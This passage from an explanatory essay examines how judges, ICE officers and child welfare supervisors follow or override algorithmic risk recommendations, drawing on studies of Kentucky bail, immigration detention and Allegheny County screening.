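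*Man and machine* (2026) reports that age, marital status, employment and race also predicted judges' departures. Being young raised the score because young people reoffend more, but judges were often lenient to young defendants. They could have accepted the prediction and still been lenient, since many people think a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same theft, and a risk score doesn't measure how much punishment someone deserves. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* reports that Black defendants received sentences 12% to 24% longer than others with the same score. The data don't show why judges made individual decisions, but no permissible reason obviously explains a gap that large. Judges were allowed to ignore the risk assessment without giving a reason, so any explanation stayed off the record.

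*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports Stevenson and Doleac's estimate that if judges had strictly followed the risk scores, incarceration would have been less likely, reoffending would have risen slightly, and young defendants would have received relatively longer sentences. Whether that trade-off is good depends on how much weight a court gives to youth as a reason for mercy. The 2018 figures are also ageing, since they cover roughly 2000 to 2015 and concern a simple points system, but papers published in 2026 still cite evidence from Virginia when they discuss how judges use scores at sentencing.

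### Pennsylvania's ignored tool

Pennsylvania introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020, ten years after the legislature ordered one. It assigns up to 18 points for age, sex, previous convictions and similar facts. Defendants under 21 receive five points for age, and those over 49 receive none. Earlier designs showed judges the score, but the state's sentencing commission removed it after more than 100 mostly hostile submissions from the public. Judges now see only "Additional Information" for low-risk and high-risk defendants, and "NA" for those in between. The first label is supposed to prompt judges to order a background report, which might suggest an alternative to prison.

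For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal judges in five counties. Only two regularly consulted the risk assessment tool, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report. Several did not know where on the form it appeared. One could not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk assessment than most. Judges' accounts of their own independence deserve some suspicion, but here they were consistent with the sentencing commission's data, which showed no change in the rate at which judges ordered reports.

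Distrust of algorithms only partly explains this. About half the judges worried that a formula would ignore a defendant's humanity, and one said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But most wanted more data at sentencing, and a narrow majority supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process. Pruss blames organisational factors. Judges had settled habits about ordering reports, many found the reports unhelpful, and the pandemic had disrupted their training. A report could also take 60 days or more, so a judge who followed the label and ordered one for a low-risk defendant might keep him in jail longer while he waited.

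Most of Pruss's judges ignored the risk label rather than overriding it. To override it, they would have had to consider it and find something that counted for more. They ignored it because it didn't bear on anything they were trying to decide, not because they had adopted a principle of excluding scores, as a court might exclude an unlawful confession. Yet nearly all of the same judges told Pruss that they complied with Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines, which appear on the same form and give a range for the sentence itself.

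## Bail in Kentucky

Pennsylvania's judges ignored a risk label and followed guidelines, but the two differ in too many ways to tell whether it mattered that the guidelines recommended a specific action. Kentucky offers a cleaner test because its bail judges already had access to risk levels when, in June 2011, a new law attached a recommended decision to some of those levels and left the scoring unchanged.

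A judge who sets money bail requires an arrested person to deposit a sum before leaving jail to await trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail. Bail is meant to bring defendants back to court and protect the public, so the judge must estimate what each person would do if released. In the Kentucky research, "lenient bail" means release without payment.

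### The points and the recommendation

Within 24 hours of an arrest, a pretrial officer telephoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged crime, and the judge decided within a few minutes. The officer had also scored the defendant on the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a list of 12 yes-or-no questions. An invented defendant, Mr Cole, would score as follows:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
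| He faces a new charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| He has no verified local address for the past year | 2 |
| He has earlier misdemeanour convictions | 2 |
| He has a history of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| Total | 13 |

A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Cole is at the top of the moderate range, and one earlier felony conviction would add a point and make him high risk. Officers told judges the risk level but not the points.

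House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, recommended lenient bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) explains that a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

The legislature's choice of cut-off did not follow from the scores. About 90% of cases scored low or moderate, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. To match the judges' practice, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency for scores below 4 instead of below 14.

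### Separating the recommendation from the information

If recommendations affect judges only by informing them, this one should not have changed their decisions. A judge who already knew that Cole's risk was moderate learned nothing more about him from a recommendation that covered everyone at moderate risk. Albright tested this on about 131,000 cases (one of her tables lists 142,466) from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring stayed the same. She left out offences for which the new law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because the disappearance of those cases from the jails would have changed the mix of defendants.

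She first compared low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, before and after the law. For defendants covered by the recommendation, the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about half. The rate for high-risk defendants showed no similar rise.

She then compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. After the law, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because judges reacted to the word "high" and partly because more of the people just above the cut-off had felony convictions. The gap therefore grew by 6.2 points. Since 16% of people with a score of 14 received lenient bail, 6.2 points is a relative increase of about 40%.

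The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the 6.2 points may come from judges hearing the level for the first time. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using the levels by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient bail across that boundary was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges reacted to the levels in the same way before and after the law, they had been using them in about 80% (7.9 ÷ 9.9) of the earlier cases.

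At the higher cut-off, the full effect of the level can then be at most 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8), and only a fifth of that was new. The recommendation's own effect is therefore between 4.6 points (6.2 − 0.2 × 8.1) and 6.2 points, which is a 30% to 40% increase in lenient bail. This range allows for uncertainty about how often judges used the levels, but not for sampling error. Less than three months of the data came from before the law. An earlier draft, which McKay summarises, put the increase just below the cut-off at 50%.

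Another check looked at people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of zero. A judge can see without a label that such a person is low risk, but the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The recommendation thus had an effect that information cannot easily explain, but it did not determine the decision. Near the cut-off, it changed about five or six decisions in every 100. Across all the cases it covered, judges still required money or ordered detention about half the time. Officials who treated the recommendation as Clara treats hers would have followed it more often.

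### Sharing the blame

In Albright's explanation, people can see a judge's mistake when she releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when she detains someone who would have behaved well. Judges who worry about their reputations therefore have a reason to be harsh, and a recommendation of leniency weakens that reason. McKay quotes Albright as saying that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

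Her direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Judges in New York said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a person who went on to kill, and critics pointed out that the low bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, offer a more general model. Let *a* be the loss from detaining someone needlessly and *b* the loss from releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime. A judge who wants to minimise the expected loss releases a defendant if his risk is no higher than *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). McLaughlin and Spiess then assume that the judge's loss from a mistake is larger if she made it by departing from a recommendation, but that a departure that turns out well adds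 no loss.

The table below shows how the judge's threshold changes, using invented harm values of 1 for a needless detention and 4 for a bad release. The third row applies Albright's explanation to the same formula.

| What the judge has in front of her | Needless detention | Bad release | Highest risk at which she releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| A recommendation to detain, with 5 added if she departs and is wrong | 1 | 9 | 10% |
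| A recommendation to release, which halves the blame for a bad release | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| A recommendation to release, with 1 added if she departs and is wrong | 2 | 4 | 33% |

Less blame for following a recommendation can therefore have the same effect as more blame for departing from it. In Kentucky, less blame for following is the more likely explanation because, as McLaughlin and Spiess point out, needless detention rarely attracts scrutiny.

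In the model, a judge can also have good information and still make the wrong decision. Suppose she has read the recommendation to detain, considered everything else she knows and put a man's risk at 15%. Leaving the extra penalty aside, she should release him, but the penalty leads her to detain him. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can produce worse decisions than no recommendation. They suggest that designers issue the distorting recommendation less often and sometimes give none in doubtful cases. The penalty may come from the judge herself rather than from voters or superiors, because people tend to feel losses more sharply than equal gains and she may measure her loss against the outcome of following the recommendation.

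### Is cover an exclusionary reason?

Protection from blame, like a threat, gives a judge an ordinary reason of self-interest, which she weighs against her other reasons. In the third row of the table, she releases a defendant whose risk is 30% but requires money bail if a new fact raises the risk to 40%.

A large enough penalty can nevertheless look like exclusion. If the judge faced an added penalty of 95 for a bad release after departing from a recommendation to detain, she would release only people whose risk was at most 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. Unlike Clara, she would still release a man she knew to be harmless, but few case files could make her that certain, so an observer might see her follow every recommendation to detain. The difference would matter to anyone trying to change her behaviour. If her superiors promised not to punish honest mistakes, she would start using her own judgement, whereas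 Clara would not, because Clara believes that the recommendation has replaced her reasons.

In Kentucky, having cover from blame may have improved some judges' reasoning. Bail law does not allow a judge to detain someone to protect her own career, so fear of blame should never have counted. The recommendation undercut this bad reason for detention to the extent that it removed the fear, much as Dave undercut Kelly's promise to meet him by releasing her from it. The judge could then act on what she thought of the defendant. But cover can go too far if a judge releases someone she considers dangerous because the legislature will take the blame.

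Another explanation of Albright's results does involve exclusion. A judge might accept that the legislature is entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear, and so set aside her own view on that while still estimating Cole's risk herself. Her threshold would move as it does in the table, but out of deference to the legislature. Albright's comparison doesn't test this explanation, because it is between recommendations that inform judges and recommendations that change their incentives, and bail records do not show judges' motives. Comparing judges who face re-election with judges about to retire could separate the explanations. Cover should matter more to judges who could lose their posts, while respect for the legislature's authority should not depend on whether they face re-election.

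Megan Stevenson, who also co-wrote the Virginia sentencing study, examined the Kentucky reform first, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that its effect faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Albright's findings are compatible with this, because she isolates one part of the reform in its first two years, while Stevenson studied the whole reform over a longer period. The fading is hard to explain if judges had accepted the recommendation as binding, because the legislature still had the same authority. The recommendation could have become less effective as cover if voters kept blaming judges for releases that ended badly, but that is a guess. Kentucky also replaced its scoring tool in July 2013, so longer comparisons have to account for that change.

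### How good are judges' overrides?

Whether a return to old habits does any harm depends on how well judges decide when they depart from the recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against their discretion. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, and it recommended detention for anyone with the highest score for a new arrest. Judges could override it for any reason, and they overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

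Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the city had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does will match its performance, whether the judge prefers to release many or few. A simple count of missed hearings and new arrests would be unfair to lenient judges, who may see more of both because they release more people.

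The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues estimated this using the city's shift system, which assigns people arrested at the same time and place to different judges more or less at random. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants. If one judge releases everyone below a certain score, the misconduct rate among them is a fair estimate for all defendants below that score, including those whom other judges detained.

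When no judge releases everyone in the low-scoring group, the researchers estimate the misconduct rate at full release by extending a line through the judges' results. In an invented example, one judge releases 90% of the defendants in the lowest-scoring 80%, and 15% of those released commit misconduct. Another judge releases 95% of the same group, and the rate is 14.5%. The line through these results reaches 14% at full release, which is the estimated rate for an algorithm that releases the whole group. A judge who releases 80% of all her defendants and has a misconduct rate of 17% therefore does three percentage points worse than the algorithm's estimated rate.

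On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides. At the judges' existing release rates, their discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7% if all defendants had been released, so the people in jail were apparently less likely, on average, to commit misconduct than those released.

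The method depends on extending the line correctly, but it did not have to be extended far, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. When Angelova and colleagues replaced part of the line with the most cautious assumptions about unseen behaviour, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when they counted only violent arrests, or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. This answers the objection that judges were trying to prevent serious crimes and did not mind a few missed hearings. However, arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, because they also depend on where police patrol.

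The earlier invented example showed that most of an official's overrides could be unfounded without doing net harm. These results are more damaging to the case for discretion, because they measure the net effect of each judge's departures. The law also required the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, whereas a sentencing judge who departs from a risk score may be showing mercy.

The better judges seem to differ from the others in how they use private information. They override the algorithm no more often, and they use the facts available to it in much the same way. In a survey, they attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing an unrelated case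 in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. That case may have frightened them, though it was almost no evidence of how the next defendant would behave.

Under Raz's normal justification thesis, it seems that most of these judges should follow the algorithm and the few who do better alone need not. These few are hard to identify. Experience, sex, race, party and a law degree did not predict which judges did better, though former police officers were less likely to be among them. The estimate of 10% is also uncertain, since it corresponds to about six judges and its margin of error includes zero. The evidence that differences in skill last is stronger, because judges who did relatively well in the first half of their cases tended to do so in the second. A court could therefore learn something from a judge's record, but a judge's own confidence that she belongs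 to the 10% would be a poor reason to let her override the algorithm.

### Two randomised trials

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with results less favourable to the algorithm. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release without payment. The trial randomised whether the judge received the assessment in each case.

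Random assignment helps researchers account for the outcomes they cannot observe. The cases with and without the assessment should contain, on average, the same share of people who would offend if released. If one group has more of these people among those released, it must have fewer among those required to pay bail. Researchers can therefore compare the judges' error rates in the two groups without knowing the number of errors in either.

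Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they had not seen it and in 75.5% when they had. Their overall use of cash bail hardly changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%, because the assessment made them harsher where it recommended cash bail and more lenient where it did not. As in Virginia, an office that tracked only the overall rate would have missed these shifts. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judges' decisions more accurate. Following it in every case would have tended to produce more mistakes than the judges made, chiefly by requiring cash bail from people who would not have offended.

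The two studies measure different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict that of Angelova and colleagues. They hold the release rate fixed, which tests how well the algorithm ranks defendants. In Dane County, the recommendation also depended on the county's choice of cut-off, which was harsher than the judges' own. An algorithm that ranks defendants well will still do poorly on the Dane County measure if the cut-off is badly placed. The tools and the judges also differed, and the Dane County results come from interim data on fewer than 1,900 cases. Neither study shows that judges everywhere are better or worse than algorithms. Together they suggest that a judge can have good grounds to follow an algorithm's ranking of defendants without having the same grounds to follow its recommendation.

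In Utah, the same assessment was more lenient than the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in four counties where judges decided from written files without a hearing. When judges did not see the assessment, 52.7% of all cases ended in cash bail even though it would have recommended release. When they saw it, 46.1% of all cases ended in cash bail against its recommendation. The judges became more lenient, as Kentucky's had, but they still required cash in about seven out of ten cases in which the assessment recommended release.

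## Immigration detention after the release recommendation was removed

The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), who make a similar decision about people facing deportation, almost never override a recommendation to detain. ICE also controls the software that makes the recommendations, and on 5 June 2017 it removed the software's ability to recommend release for anyone.

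### The assessment and its outputs

Federal law requires ICE to detain some people, such as those with certain criminal convictions. ICE may release others on a bond of at least $1,500 or on conditions. Regulations require it to decide individually whether each of these people is dangerous or likely to abscond. ICE normally makes this decision within 48 hours of taking someone into custody.

Since January 2013, officers across the country have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes its four parts. The officer first records any "special vulnerability", such as pregnancy, serious mental illness or sole responsibility for a child. The program then checks whether detention is mandatory, and scores the person's danger to the public, largely from criminal records, and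 their risk of flight. The flight score originally depended on facts such as family ties, a stable address and having a lawyer. The program rates each score low, medium or high and combines the two ratings into a recommendation.

ICE's risk assessment tool originally had four possible recommendations: release, detention with a suggested bond, detention without bond, and referral to a supervisor. The officer must agree or disagree with the recommendation and explain any disagreement, and a supervisor makes the final decision. ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in 2017, leaving only referral and detention without bond, though officers kept their power to release people. The ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said it made the 2017 change to match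 President Trump's order to end "catch and release".

### How officers' dissent changed the tool

Even before the release recommendation was removed, officers dissented from the assessment more often when it rated someone a low risk to public safety than when it rated them a high risk. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) studied 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016. Under an early version of the assessment, officers dissented in 32.6% of low-risk cases and 17.8% of high-risk cases. Under the version in use before the 2016 election, they dissented in 20.3% of low-risk cases and 1.7% of high-risk cases.

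Some of this dissent was unrelated to the people whose cases officers were deciding. On Monday 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president, which could hardly have helped an officer judge whether a particular person was dangerous. Dissent in low-risk cases averaged 26% over about six weeks around that date, but it reached 43.5% on the Tuesday and 53.1% on the Wednesday. The rise was brief, and each daily figure is based on roughly a hundred cases.

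ICE responded to dissent by revising the tool. In January 2014 the agency told field offices that new scoring would give more weight to criminal records, so that supervisors would need to override fewer recommendations. Some later revisions were more lenient. In February 2015, for example, ICE stopped counting most traffic offences, such as driving without a licence, as signs of danger. But the same revision replaced nearly all the flight-risk factors with others, such as how recently someone had entered the country or received a removal order.

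Evans and Koulish needed four years and a lawsuit to obtain the scoring rules for *Manipulating Risk* (2020). They argue that the new factors reflected the government's deportation priorities rather than the likelihood that someone would abscond. If so, an officer who sensibly treated a "high flight risk" rating as evidence would have misunderstood what it measured.

Officers dissented less often over time, but this is poor evidence that they had learned to defer, since ICE had moved the recommendations closer to what officers already did. The revisions also weaken any justification for deference under Raz's normal justification thesis. The assessment was supposed to correct a habit of detaining too many people. The more closely ICE fitted it to that habit, the less reason there was to expect officers to decide better by following the recommendations.

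### What changed on 5 June 2017

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, estimated the effect of the 2017 change using regression discontinuity in time. This method fits one trend to decisions before a date and another to decisions after it, then measures the gap between them on that date. The people ICE arrested just before 5 June should have been much like those it arrested just after, so a sudden gap probably comes from something that changed that day. A slow shift towards arresting people without criminal records would affect the trends but not create a gap.

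Hausman found that the share of people released, with or without bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. The tool now recommended detention in more than 90% of cases, yet officers became only slightly more likely to override that recommendation. When they ordered a release, supervisors overruled them more often than before.

The method cannot separate changes that ICE made at the same time. As well as removing the release recommendation, the update made referrals to supervisors two-thirds less common and altered the flight-risk scores. Hausman says he could not measure how much of the effect came from the scores and how much from the recommendations. The following figures are invented, but they are roughly consistent with his results and show why the combination matters:

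| Recommendation | Cases before | Released before | Cases after | Released after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | 700 | 7 | 920 | 23 |
| Refer to a supervisor | 240 | 72 | 80 | 24 |
| Release | 60 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 103 | 1,000 | 47 |

Releases fall by 56 in this example. Ending release recommendations reduces releases by 24. The cut in referrals attracted less attention but reduces them by twice as many, 48. Additional overrides restore 16.

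The example also shows how to judge the slight rise in overrides. If officers and supervisors had kept releasing the same people as before, they would have released 79 of the 920 people whom the tool now recommended detaining, and the override rate would have risen from 1% to 8.6%. In the example, it rises only to 2.5%. Hausman's results imply that the actual rise also fell short, but not by exactly how much. Some people whom ICE would have released in May stayed in detention in June because of the update.

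### Deference, obedience or agreement

A recommendation that covers nine people in ten is weak evidence about any one of them. If the tool recommended detention for everybody, it would do so for harmless and dangerous people alike, and an officer who treated the recommendation as evidence, as Asha does, would give it no weight. The tool also continued to rate each person's danger and flight risk. Between June 2017 and September 2019, ICE in New York detained without bond 310 of the 322 people whom the tool rated low on both, so its risk ratings cannot explain those decisions.

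The recommendation's official source may therefore have given officers a content-independent reason to detain. But that reason would also have applied when the tool recommended release. Before the change, officers overrode release recommendations well over half the time and almost never overrode recommendations to detain. This asymmetry is strong evidence that they did not defer to the tool as such.

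Officers' support for detention explains the asymmetry better. Officers who thought ICE should detain most people would reject lenient recommendations and accept harsh ones, as Koulish and Calvo's figures suggest they did. But it does not explain the sudden fall in releases. Officers who favoured detention could already detain people in May, and their opinions are unlikely to have changed on 5 June.

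Obedience to a policy fits the timing better. In a memo implementing the president's orders, ICE said it would work to detain people until it had decided whether to remove them. Koulish and Evans found that New York officers were already dissenting from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, so the policy had some effect before the software changed. The update then applied the policy to individual cases, and supervisors reinforced it by overruling releases. An officer who detained someone to follow the policy was deferring to her managers, and she learned what they wanted from the recommendation.

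The earlier release recommendations came from the same managers, but ICE had never presented them as orders. Evans and Koulish report that training materials told supervisors to override the tool when it conflicted with local policy on detention and bond. The earlier recommendations therefore give little reason to rule out obedience. The most plausible explanation is that agreement accounts for most detentions and obedience for much of the fall in June.

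Officers may have followed the tool's recommendations simply because they feared their supervisors, without treating the recommendations as exclusionary reasons. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may follow recommendations more than judges do because they lack judges' independence. The update also changed which decisions required an explanation. Before June 2017, an officer who detained someone against a release recommendation had to say why. Afterwards, an officer could detain the same person without disagreeing with the tool, but still had to give reasons for releasing someone the tool recommended detaining. Even in New York, 12 of the 322 low-risk people were released or given bond, so some facts could apparently still change a decision, though the figures do not show which.

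ICE changed its detention policy partly by changing a software setting so that the tool could no longer recommend release. Hausman suggests that agencies should make such changes as openly as any other policy change. A written order to detain low-risk people would have been easier to notice, and easier to challenge because the regulations require an individual decision. The Intercept reports that the form ICE gave detainees included only its decision to detain them, not their risk ratings or the tool's recommendation.

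### *Velesaca v. Decker*

ICE arrested Jose Velesaca in New York in January 2020 and detained him without bond. He brought a class action alleging that the agency's New York field office had stopped releasing almost anyone in mid-2017 and no longer considered people individually. In an Hellerstein (2020), in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, the federal judge Alvin Hellerstein set out figures that Hausman had prepared for the plaintiffs:

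| Decisions in New York | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: released without bond | 16% | Under 2% |
| All cases: bond set | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| Low danger and low flight risk: detained without bond | 53% | 96% |

ICE denied that it had a no-release policy. It said its officers considered each case, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with convictions or pending charges. It also said more people were missing their immigration hearings after release. These points might explain some of the overall increase in detention, but they are less persuasive as reasons for detaining people whom ICE's own tool rated low risk for both danger to the public and flight.

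The fall in New York was also much larger than the national drop that Hausman later measured, although the same update applied everywhere. The comparison is imperfect because the New York figures average several years, whereas the national estimate is for a single date. Even so, it suggests that something besides the software contributed to the fall in New York.

Individual review would not have freed everyone. An immigration judge considered Velesaca's case in March 2020 and refused him bond because of his drink-driving record. But according to the lawsuit, about 40% of detainees were released on bond through such hearings, often after weeks or months in jail. This figure suggests that many people had a reasonable case for release, though it does not show that the officers were wrong in 40% of cases, because the judges may have had evidence that the officers lacked.

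Judge Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs would probably prove the policy existed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker* reports that ICE conceded such a policy would conflict with the statute and regulations, at least without a public comment process. On 31 March 2020, Hellerstein barred ICE's New York office from using any practice stricter than those it had used before 6 June 2017. In a motion that December, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) told him that ICE was still using the modified tool.

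The parties settled in March 2022. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022) required officers to record the main considerations in each case on a worksheet, and required ICE to train them and send data to the plaintiffs' lawyers. ICE also had to tell officers that release and bond were always available to people under discretionary detention, even though the tool might recommend neither, and that the tool "is not the final decisionmaker". The order did not restore the release recommendation, and it left ICE free to change the tool.

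This instruction was almost a direct test of deference. If officers had been detaining people because they thought the tool's recommendation bound them, releases should have risen once ICE told them it did not. But Newsday reports that from March 2022 to February 2025, 0.8% of cases ended in release and 0.4% in bond. For the last 14 months of that period, the plaintiffs' lawyers counted one release and no bonds, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025).

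In 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE had breached the settlement and that the New York office had not measurably changed its practices. *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, by the Bronx Defenders, one of the groups representing the detainees, reports that he ordered a compliance plan and extended the monitoring. The instruction may have failed because ICE did little to make officers act on it. It was also unlikely to change the minds of officers who favoured detention, or to stop supervisors from overruling those who did not.

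### The tool's recent use

According to HSToday, a 2024 report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that ICE had not completed the assessment for 79,977 of the 244,376 people it detained in the 2023 fiscal year, or 33%. The New York and Newark offices completed every required assessment, but Denver completed only about a quarter. Officers in areas with low completion rates, such as Houston, claimed that each field office could do things its own way. Officers cannot have deferred to recommendations that the tool never produced, so ICE must have detained many people for other reasons.

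The inspector general also found that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool had recommended detaining, or about 3%. In a sample of 266 of these releases, officers and supervisors had not adequately justified 190. Better explanations would be useful, especially for the 328 people whom the tool had rated a high risk to public safety. But the tool never recommends release, so an officer who detains a low-risk person on its recommendation has not departed from it. An audit of departures can therefore identify unexplained releases but not unexplained detentions.

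The inspector general recommended that ICE establish a formal policy on how officers should use the assessment and explain their departures from it, and that ICE put an office in charge of the assessment. ICE accepted both recommendations. The first is now closed, but the second remains open. No office has been in charge of the assessment since the previous one disbanded in January 2017, five months before the release recommendation was removed.

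## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

Child welfare supervisors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have overridden their screening tool far more often than ICE officers override recommendations to detain. A high score makes investigating the family the default, and supervisors must justify any departure in writing. In the tool's first two years, they departed from the default in 39% of cases. The county has published its rules and shared its data with outside researchers, who have examined when staff followed the scores.

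### From the call to the decision

Suppose a school nurse calls the county's hotline about Liam, a 14-year-old who often arrives hungry and in dirty clothes. A call screener writes down the allegation, identifies everyone in the household and checks their names against county records. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate allegations of physical or sexual abuse. The nurse has described possible neglect, so the county may either investigate or dismiss the report.

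The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county's Department of Human Services (DHS) introduced in August 2016. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), written by the tool's developers, explains that the second version used child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records. This version predicts whether a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, and scores the child from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of past referrals, so a score of 20 puts the child in the 5% with the highest predicted risk. The household receives the highest score of any child in it, so if Liam scores 19 and his younger sister 12, the household's score is 19.

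The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. Allegheny County DHS (2024) sets out the defaults:

| Household | What staff see | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 18 to 20, with at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", without the number | Investigate |
| Score of 1 to 12, with every child aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", without the number | Do not investigate |
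| Any other household with a score | The number | None |

Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) tells staff and the public that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions". A supervisor who decides against investigating Liam's family must explicitly override the default and write down why, and the county reviews these overrides. Until November 2018, staff saw a stricter label for such households, "mandatory screen-in". Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that this label set a default and did not require anyone to investigate.

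From December 2016 to November 2018, the county investigated 61% of "mandatory" referrals, and staff overrode the label on the rest. It investigated 47% of other high-scoring referrals, 42% of medium ones and 31% of low ones. A shortage of investigators cannot explain the overrides. The county investigated about 41% of all these referrals, and only about a quarter were labelled "mandatory", so it could have investigated every mandatory referral by investigating fewer of the others.

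### What the default leaves out

A score and a child's age determine the default for Liam's household. Until the supervisor steps in, the default excludes her view of how serious the nurse's report is, whether the family's history still matters, whether things are improving and whether a visit would help. Screeners told the county's evaluators that the score missed things like this, including services that were already helping a family.

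Once the supervisor decides to override the default, she can take all these considerations into account again. The default is therefore closer to one of Schauer's presumptive rules than to the exclusion that Clara accepts. But the display makes weighing harder, because a supervisor who sees "high-risk protocol" can't tell a score of 18 from a score of 20 and so can't give the higher score more weight.

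If the supervisor lets the high-risk default stand, the investigator can still weigh the facts it excluded. The investigator never sees the score, and decides whether to open a case after visiting the family. Removing Liam would require a court order. The default therefore determines only whether someone investigates, though a family cannot undo an investigation once it has happened. When the county dismisses a report under the low-risk default, nobody weighs the excluded facts unless the supervisor overrides the default or someone calls again.

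The second version of the tool also changed which facts staff should treat as private information. The first version did not use the current allegation, so a supervisor who discounted a high score because the allegation was minor was adding information the score lacked. Screeners asked the county to include the allegation, and since November 2018 the score has reflected the type of maltreatment alleged. A supervisor who discounts a score because the report is "only" about neglect may now be counting that fact twice. The score still does not take into account the nurse's detailed description of Liam.

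### Scores that were wrong

While the first version was in use, faulty database queries sometimes returned zero for facts such as a family's past contact with child welfare services, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether staff followed mistaken scores. They compared the score staff saw with the score the model would have produced from correct data. If staff had simply followed the score they saw, they would have investigated households with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was correct.

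The study covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool's introduction. It left out cases in which the law required an investigation or the county already had one open.

| What staff saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| A score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was right or too high | About 30% |
| "Mandatory screen-in", all cases | 66% |
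| "Mandatory screen-in", shown by mistake | 57% |

Staff clearly were not treating the score as an exclusionary reason, because differences in families' circumstances changed their decisions even when the displayed score was the same. The additional investigations also seem to have been worthwhile. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators, who saw no scores, accepted more than half of those with underestimated scores for services, compared with 15% of the others.

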